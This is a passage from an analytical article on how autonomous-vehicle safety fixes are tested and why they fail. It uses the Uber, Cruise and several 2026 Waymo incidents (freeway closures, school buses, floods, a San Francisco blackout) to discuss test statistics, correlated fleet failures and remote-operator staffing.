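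The robotaxi's perception had worked well until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It first detected her 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and it tracked her consistently until about two seconds before that impact. Its frame-by-frame score over those 38 seconds would have been about 95% or better, compared with zero for the labels that Uber's system gave Herzberg.

The prediction that she would clear the robotaxi's lane in time was also correct. The robotaxi acted on that prediction by more than doubling its speed while she was still in front of it. Koopman argues that accelerating was inconsistent with a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks, and that it left less time to react to a surprise.

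The software compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with the robotaxi's path, but did not check whether the two might hit each other. Their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision about two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian and nearly five seconds before the robotaxi did. Scoring each prediction separately would not have revealed the missing check.

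It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. If it had reacted only then, it would have had to brake instantly. But it could have started slowing about 2.1 seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit her. Exponent concluded that even reacting to the first collision might not have prevented the second, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. It also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, and that braking even slightly earlier might have made the impact less severe.

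### Pulling over with someone underneath

After the impact, the robotaxi's software selected between an emergency stop and a move to the side of the road. The selection depended partly on which side of the vehicle had been hit, which the software inferred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant laser scanners could detect only one raised leg. The software placed her beside the robotaxi instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact, and directed the vehicle to stop in the outermost lane.

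The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved off to find an acceptable position. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not recognise or track them. The robotaxi stopped after 20 feet only because her body obstructed a wheel and triggered a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

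Classifying the pedestrian correctly would not have prevented the dragging. After a collision, the software treated any object as a possible person unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large, so according to Exponent its trouble recognising her did not affect its response. The software needed her position at the moment when its sensors were least able to provide it. A position error of about a metre, lasting a few frames, would barely change the average error over an ordinary drive, but here it determined whether the robotaxi stayed still.

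The robotaxi's next action also came too soon for anyone to correct it. Cruise had no operator in the vehicle, but its remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the robotaxi was still pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, even if that meant briefly blocking a lane. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for obstructing traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane instead. Clearing the lane is useful after a minor scrape but about the worst thing to do when a person is under the car, and the robotaxi was wrong about whether anyone was there.

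Ordinary driving records contain little evidence about what a car will do with a person underneath it, because this situation arises only after the car has hit someone. According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in more than five million miles. The day after the crash, engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a repair. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and another senior executive decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". But a low overall crash rate did not show what the same software would do after another such collision, which was the engineers' concern.

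### Repairs, and how far they had been tested

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and made braking build up four times as quickly. By the rough calculation above, this faster braking alone would have reduced the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph if it had started 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber also began keeping Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people in each car, and used a camera system to alert the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

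Uber then simulated the crash with the new software. The system recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. This simulation repeated the crash that had prompted the repair, and a repair can pass such a test and still fail on the road, as Waymo's experience in freeway construction zones later showed.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But at the time of the report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Braking distances are much longer at 45 mph, so the software has to react to objects much farther away. The low-speed tests did not show how often the software would brake unnecessarily at the higher speed.

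Cruise paused its driving operations, updated its software and recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its January 2024 statement, Cruise wrote that the update addressed the underlying issues, but it did not describe a test of the update. Vogt resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

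California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had tried to show officials the full video, often over a poor internet connection, without mentioning the dragging. It did not find that they had meant to deceive anyone. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to NHTSA, so crash statistics compiled from those reports would have included the collision but not the dragging.

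Neither crash shows how often current systems make similar mistakes. The Uber crash involved an experimental system from 2018, and the Cruise crash involved software that the company replaced in 2023. Investigators studied both because the outcomes were so severe. Nobody counted the times when the same design choices did no harm, or when Uber's delay spared a following driver from a needless emergency stop. Engineers can still check another system for the same weaknesses by deliberately introducing the errors in simulation. They could switch a pedestrian's label every few frames, or report a frontal collision as a side impact, and see what the car does.

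## Waymo and freeway construction zones: a repair that failed on the road

Uber checked its repair by simulating the crash that had prompted it. Waymo's repair, for a different fault, faced a harder test because several thousand robotaxis returned to public roads with it. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 after its robotaxis had repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. By October they were driving into closed lanes again, and in November California barred them from its freeways.

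### From the first freeway rides to California's order

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first incursions in its recall filings happened five months later. The table's entries for April to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 17 June, and from the amended version it sent on 2 July. For the second recall, in November, the table follows two press accounts of the filing, Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). The terms of California's order come from a statement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), reported in MyNewsLA's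 *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A robotaxi drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | The same thing happened five more times in Phoenix |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes |
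| 18 May | Seven robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee met about these events and restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software, and on 25 June it began to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes |
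| 6 November | Waymo made a change meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three robotaxis entered lanes that cones marked as closed |
| 11 November | The DMV barred driverless Waymo vehicles from all California freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

The accounts differ on two dates. MyNewsLA puts the return to freeways in late July, a month later than the amended filing does. Waymo's cars may have gone back before its passengers did, but neither source explains the gap. The DMV also cited an incursion by three robotaxis on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates it to 5 November, not 9 November. The incursions on those two dates were probably separate events, because the filing counts eight incidents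 up to 6 November and then adds three. If so, the last three robotaxis entered closed lanes three days after Waymo's latest attempt to keep them out.

The DMV's other example, which involved no construction, was on 6 November, when a robotaxi on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The agency concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because its cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and repairs. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, but Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

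Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing in the closed lanes. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply. The lack of collisions is reassuring, but eleven incursions are too few to show that an incursion is safe. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, eleven incursions without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of nearly one in four.

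### Missing a closure, or seeing it and driving in anyway

In its June filing, Waymo said that in the Bay Area incursions the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception error and the second is a decision error. The Phoenix cars had not recognised the ramp-closure signs, which suggests a perception error. Waymo did not specify how many of the seven Bay Area cases had each cause.

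The two errors can be closely linked. Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a broken-down truck that partly blocks its lane. Its planner assigns a penalty of 50 to staying behind the truck and 100 to driving in a closed lane. There are cones beside the next lane, and the perception software estimates a 40% chance that the lane is closed. The expected penalty for moving over is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is less than 50, so the robotaxi moves over and enters a construction zone.

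Engineers could prevent this by changing either part. If better perception raised the estimate to 90%, the expected penalty for moving over would be 90, and the robotaxi would stay where it was. It would also stay if they instead doubled the penalty for entering a closed lane, which would raise the expected penalty to 80. A video of the incursion would look the same whichever part was at fault, so an investigator would need the software's internal records to tell.

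Doubling the penalty for entering a closed lane also makes the robotaxi wait behind a hazard more often when the next lane is open. It used to stay behind the truck only if it estimated at least a 50% chance that the next lane was closed. Now it stays at anything above 25%. Better perception would not have this drawback, but it can't correct a planner whose penalties are set wrong. If the penalty for a closed lane had been only 40, the robotaxi would have driven in even with an estimated 100% chance of closure.

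Engineers can test for perception errors on recordings of closed lanes, and could start with those from 18 May. Finding decision errors requires a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a track, because software that recognises the cones sooner will slow down or change lanes sooner than the recorded car did, and the recording will no longer show what the car would encounter.

A second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November, covering the same 4,488 vehicles, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer until something temporarily hid the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. As with Uber's discarded tracks, a system could recognise the officer in every frame where the officer is visible and still fail if it forgets the instruction.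 Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November, but it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recall.

### What Waymo changed in April and June

After the Phoenix events, Waymo first made operational changes that improved its awareness of freeway closures and its response to them. These changes suited the Phoenix closures, which road crews had planned in advance. In the Bay Area incursions, however, the cars were already on the freeway, next to a closed lane, and drove into it between the cones. Keeping cars off closed ramps would not have prevented that. Waymo did not state in the filing when the first restrictions ended or whether they had applied in the Bay Area.

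According to the amended filing, the software in the June update was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also introduced better ways to identify planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

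Slowing down and remote help deal with what a car does after it has made a mistake, which was also the problem in Cruise's San Francisco crash. CBS News quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo when it drove into a construction zone in May. He recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The police chased the car, which left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. Workers have more time to get away from a car that enters a closed lane at walking pace than from one at freeway speed, so the update may have made incursions less dangerous even if it did not stop them.

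### How much 300 successful tests would prove

Suppose Waymo had tested the new software on 300 closures and it had stayed out of all of them. The 300 is invented, because Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of tests. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1%. If the fleet then met 2,000 closures on real roads, a 1% rate would mean about 20 incursions. The next table shows the probability of passing such a test at various failure rates.

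| True failure rate per closure | Chance of no failures in 300 tests | Expected incursions in 2,000 real closures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2 |
| 0.05% | 86% | 1 |

Software that fails at one closure in a thousand would pass the test about three times out of four. It would also have an 86% chance of driving into at least one closed lane within the next 2,000 closures. Engineers would need about 6,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the fleet should expect no more than one incursion in 2,000 closures.

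These figures are valid only if the tests are independent. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. If several cars with the same software met the same row of cones, their failures are closer to one trial than to seven. Similarly, three hundred successful simulated passes by one closure, with small changes in speed and lighting, would provide little evidence of how the software would handle a closure laid out by a different crew.

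They also assume that the tests contain the same mix of closures as the road. Suppose that 290 of the 300 tests involve closed ramps, which the software always handles correctly, and that ten involve a gap between cones, where it fails 10% of the time. The software has a 35% chance of passing all ten. If the roads have the same mix as the tests, 2,000 closures will produce about seven incursions. If Waymo then expands to an area where one closure in five has such a gap, the same software will produce 40 incursions in 2,000 closures.

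### New roads, new cars and new behaviour

Waymo added freeway rides in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September, CBS News reports, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* describes a larger service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego from August. Each new area may have unfamiliar signs and road markings, and its road crews may have different habits. Such differences are distribution shift caused by the company's own growth. Much of this is covariate shift, because a closed lane is still closed however the crew has marked it.

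New territory can't fully explain the failures, because the incursion near Burlingame happened in the Bay Area, where Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways for a year. A construction crew can change a road overnight, so a car may meet a new layout on a route the fleet has driven thousands of times. When a declared operational design domain includes freeways, the situations it covers therefore keep changing even if its boundary on the map stays the same.

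The vehicles also changed between the two recalls. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because none of its other vehicles could drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recall also covered the sixth generation, and Wilkins reports that both generations were involved in the autumn incidents. This suggests Waymo had started sending the newer vehicles onto freeways in the meantime, so evidence from the older ones may not have fully applied to them.

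The repair also changes the situations a car encounters. If the car slows down for a possible construction zone, it will sometimes be moving slowly in fast traffic, and drivers behind it will have to brake. If it won't enter a coned-off lane, it may have to stop behind a hazard and then merge from a standstill. The old software seldom got into these situations, so its driving records contain few examples of them. As with DAgger, engineers have to run the new policy to find out where it goes wrong.

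With so many changes, it is hard to tell how much the June repair helped. Waymo's filings list 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and press accounts of the second filing list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the fleet met the same number of closures in both periods, the failure rate per closure fell by about 15%. If it met three times as many in the second period, the rate fell by about 72%. Neither filing gives the number of closures that the cars met or the number they handled correctly.

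The summer is also hard to interpret. The press accounts mention no incursions between the return to freeways and 1 October, which was at least two months. At the autumn rate, there would have been 16 or 17 in two months. If there were none, the repair seems to have worked at first, and something changed later. Freeway driving or night-time construction may have increased, or a later software release may have undone part of the repair. The last explanation is speculative, but an update did cause a new fault in another part of Waymo's driving.

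### School buses: an update that caused a fault, and a repair that may not have worked

Drivers in the United States must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the cause to a software release of 20 August.

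The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no such trouble before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the robotaxi drove on to clear the way.

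Engineers could easily miss a fault like this if they tested the parts separately. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on recorded traffic, and nobody had introduced a new rule about buses. The failure came from the interaction between the new method and the existing rules about buses. It was also a decision error much like the one on the freeways, because a sensible priority (keep out of a bus's way) overrode a more important one (stay still while children may be crossing).

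Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. On 30 October it decided to issue a repair outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the repair between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". The filing does not describe that validation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

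The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations in which Waymo cars passed stopped buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. At least five happened after Waymo had told the district that it had fixed the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. That delay can't explain an incident in January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating, as Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether the repair had been adequate, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the repair.

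That does not prove that the repair was useless. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while the repaired software had been on the road for almost a year. If, hypothetically, there were 12 violations in the two months before the repair and 30 in the twelve months after it, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen from 6 to 2.5. The right comparison is between the rates of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the repair.

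The later violations may also have had different causes. Waymo's repair addressed cars that stopped and then set off too soon. NHTSA had opened its first investigation after a media report about a robotaxi that, according to the agency's letter to Waymo, came out of a side street and failed to stop and remain stopped for a bus. In another reported case, a remote operator misidentified a bus. New driving software would not prevent that kind of error unless it also stopped the car from relying on the operator's answer. This case is also relevant to the freeways because part of the June remedy was to give remote staff a larger role.

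Whether a repair succeeds also depends on the target. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and BGR reports that Waymo considered its updated system better than human drivers. A repaired system could meet that standard and still commit several violations a year in one school district. NHTSA set a stricter test in its query by asking whether the update stopped the cars from passing buses.

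### Flooded roads: keeping the car away from the problem

When engineers cannot yet show that a repair works, they can keep the car away from the conditions that require it. Waymo did this after 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi came to a flooded road in San Antonio that had a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The car would have passed a perception test because it detected the water, but it wrongly decided to slow down instead of stopping.

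Waymo changed the car's operational design domain the same day. It used weather information and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles and used these limits as a temporary remedy while it developed a permanent one.

Such a limit is easier to validate than new driving behaviour because engineers only have to show that the car stays away from deep water, not that it judges the water correctly. But they have to know where the water will be, and a sudden storm can flood a road that the restrictions leave open. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas. This restriction covered a much larger area, so Waymo needed a less precise forecast of where flooding would occur.

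The freeway pause in November is reliable for a similar reason. The freeway is on the map, so the software can exclude it without having to recognise cones or a lane closure that may have appeared overnight. But the pause makes trips longer for passengers and stops the cars from gaining driverless experience of the situations that Waymo has to show they can handle.

### The evidence that California has asked for

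To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. That requirement covers both perception and decisions. In its statement, the DMV does not specify how many tests would be enough or what failure rate it would accept, and Potter reports that the agency has given no timeline.

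The recall filings contain little that outsiders could use to judge such evidence. For the June repair, they do not include how many closures Waymo tested, how many were simulated, which layouts it covered or what result it required before sending cars back. They also do not indicate whether the new software would have avoided the incursions of April and May. Waymo may have strong answers to all of these questions, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether it ran too few tests, left out the layouts that later caused trouble, or relied on a simulator that was too easy.

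Waymo is continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. These cars encounter real closures at much lower risk, but a careful specialist will take over before the car enters a closed lane, so engineers have to work out, usually in simulation, whether it would have stopped by itself. Fifty test cars that each met two closures a night would need 60 nights to reach 6,000 closures, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever engineers change the software.

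## The San Francisco power cut: one failure across a whole fleet

The seven Waymo cars that entered closed Bay Area lanes on one day in May 2026 probably did not fail independently. Waymo's cars had already failed together on a much larger scale on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, and they crossed thousands of them that day. But they also stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, sometimes blocking ambulances, fire crews and buses.

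### From dark signals to a suspended service

A Waymo car is meant to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that the car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and that it waits until somebody handles the request. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

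Waymo's remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published, Waymo says they answer questions or suggest a path, which the car's software can reject. A reply normally takes seconds.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The start time of the power cut comes from *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* (Mexico Business News).

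| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Earliest dark signals in Waymo's account |
| 1:09 p.m. | The power cut began |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and replies slowed |
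| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out, and a stopped Waymo car delayed it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers asked Waymo to remove a car that was blocking a street near a fire, and were still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city received more reports of stopped cars than at any other time |

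Reports probably peaked after the suspension because the cars were still on the road. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and cars heading to a depot had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a later city hearing. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. Waymo did not say how many different cars stopped.

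Waymo noted that the 1,593 stops may include cars that were waiting in ordinary traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, rather than failing at dark signals. It also said that only an expert review of each stop could determine whether the car had needed help. The request backlog cannot explain every blockage, because firefighters had to move the car at the substation more than two hours before the backlog formed.

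SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency thinks the true numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything.

### How many people it takes to answer 800 cars

An invented example shows how quickly such a check can exhaust the staff behind it. Suppose that 800 cars each drive for eight minutes, reach a junction where they need help, and get it in two minutes. Each car then asks every ten minutes, so the staff receive 80 requests a minute. Each request occupies somebody for two minutes, so answering them all without delay takes

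80 × 2 = 160 people

On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every 100 minutes, and 16 people can handle the requests. The company has 20 on duty to be safe.

During a power cut, those 20 people can answer ten requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 80 minutes. Each car spends eight of those minutes driving, two getting help and 70 waiting. At any moment, about 80 cars are moving, 20 are getting help and 700 are standing still.

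Waits stay short while requests are well below ten a minute, then grow steeply as requests approach that rate. This may be why Waymo saw no notable problems for the first few hours, and why smaller outages had given little warning.

Waymo's published figures do not fully explain its backlog. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Even if all the crossings had happened within one hour and each had needed a 15-second reply, about 29 people could have handled them. Either each request took much longer in the gridlock, or cars sent repeated requests, or few of the 70 staff were available. The staff serve every city from a shared pool, and each person can answer only the types of request they have trained for.

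Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Waymo sets staffing by forecasting demand by city and time of day, but it did not tell the senator the number of requests, calling it "not material" to understanding the driving system's performance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often remote staff step in.

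The telephone line for emergency services also ran short of staff. City dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA says dispatchers had also called the line five times during another emergency six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, without getting an effective response, and that Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

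### The same failure rate, with very different evenings

Suppose testing shows each car has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening. A fleet of 800 cars would then average 0.8 stalls an evening, whether the cars stall independently or a shared cause stops them all at once on one evening in 1,000.

| | Cars stall independently | A shared cause stalls all 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car stalls | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
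| Average number of stalls per evening | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of an evening with no stalls | 45% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more stalls | About 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A tow truck or two would be enough to handle the first fleet's failures. The second fleet would seem more reliable for years, until one evening it blocked streets all over the city. Both fleets have the same failure rate per car, so a developer who measured only that rate could not tell which fleet it had.

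Most real fleets lie between these extremes. If n cars each stall with probability p, and the correlation between any two cars is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always stall together), the variance of the number of stalls is

n·p·(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

With 800 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the bracket is about 9. One evening of driving by these cars then gives about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as one evening of driving by 89 independent cars.

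Waymo's cars were prone to fail together because they ran similar software, met dark signals on the same evening and depended on the same staff. Testing one car at one dark junction, with a remote worker free to answer, would not have exposed the problem. The car would have stopped, sent a request, received an answer and driven on, and the extra check would have looked like a gain in safety. To find the failure in advance, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars together with the staff answering their requests.

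Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the staffing and the late suspension. But the rule that a car should wait for an answer was part of the cars' design, and Waymo later changed how they behave in a blackout.

### Stalled cars that hold up other cars

A fleet also changes the traffic its own cars meet. A robotaxi stuck at a junction can block the one behind it, which may then ask for help too. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that robotaxis were blocking each other that Saturday, and that staff might have to free particular cars first to clear the jam. Freeing cars in the right order is difficult if the software and staff treat each car as a separate case. About a quarter of the incidents in the city's records involved more than one driverless car. GSMinfo's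 *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, describes six Waymo cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

The longer each car stays put, the worse this gets. Suppose that a stalled robotaxi causes another to stall about once every 100 minutes. If help arrives in five minutes, each stall causes 0.05 others. Those cause a few more in turn, for a total of

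1 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05 stalls

for each original one. If help takes 70 minutes, as in the staffing example, each stall causes 0.7 others and the total is 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. Beyond 100 minutes, each stall causes more than one other, and the jam grows until few robotaxis are left moving or somebody intervenes. The extra stalls also add requests to the queue, which lengthens the wait again.

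Fleet size matters for the same reason. With twice as many robotaxis on the same streets, a stalled one will probably have about twice as many others behind it. SFMTA asked the state for emergency-planning requirements that grow with the size of a company's fleet and service area.

A single driving policy is hard to test on recordings because the car's actions change what it encounters next. In this fleet, what each car encounters also depends on what the other 828 have done.

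Supervised models that serve many users can also fail together. If an update makes a photograph classifier mislabel pictures taken in snow, thousands of users will get wrong labels on the first snowy morning, and the i.i.d. assumption will be as wrong for them as it was for Waymo's cars. But one mislabelled photograph does not make the next one harder to label, so the errors do not multiply. The difference from Waymo's cars is smaller when people have to act on a model's output. A burst of false sepsis alarms can keep nurses from a patient who really is ill, much as a burst of requests kept Waymo's staff from the car blocking an ambulance. Even then, the delay does not usually make the model's next prediction harder.

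### What Waymo changed, and what regulators have found

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out" to remote staff at dark signals. In the staffing example, cutting requests by 90% would bring the number of staff needed back down from 160 to 16. SFCTA adds that Waymo gave its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system to rank problems by urgency.

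Letting cars proceed without asking staff removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic. How much this reduces safety depends on how often staff were catching real mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed. Staff also make mistakes, as when the remote operator misidentified a school bus. The blackout setting could also cause a shared failure, because marking the wrong area would affect every car there at once. Waymo's filing does not describe any test of these changes.

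Regulators have published little about the causes. At a state hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many stops there had been, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded the company for this. Waymo released the number three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it apologised but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. They found that Waymo had answered the question and approved an expansion of its service on 14 August, in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the power cut as a sign that Waymo cars might block its buses and trolleys. The staff replied that the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads, and they made no finding about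 why the cars had stopped in December. The stoppages are also not among the issues the commission set out to resolve in its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) of 4 September, though that proceeding remains open.

Within a week of the power cut, the DMV had announced that it was writing standards for remote staff, including their response times, according to Awesome Capital's *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). On 28 April 2026 it adopted rules that let it restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations, as Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports. The freeway order in November was a restriction of this kind.

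### A different cause on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time in traffic leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens were stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo acknowledged only that "several" vehicles had been affected. It blamed extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed.

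None of these accounts mentions dark signals or a backlog of requests, so the trigger seems to have been different, and the new blackout setting would not have helped. But the failures again had a shared cause, and the cars again got in one another's way. According to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, and traffic backed up into the Presidio. This time battery charge also ran short, as electric cars stuck in a long jam all use it up at the same time.

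GSMinfo reports that San Francisco now uses geofences (virtual boundaries) to keep robotaxis away from large events. This can work for fireworks, because the city knows the date and place in advance, but not for a sudden power cut or an earthquake. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company responds badly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake.

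## Waymo's 271 million miles: what driving records can prove

Driving on public roads is the most direct closed-loop test, because the traffic and weather are real. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before a low number of them is good evidence of safety.

### How many miles without a death are enough

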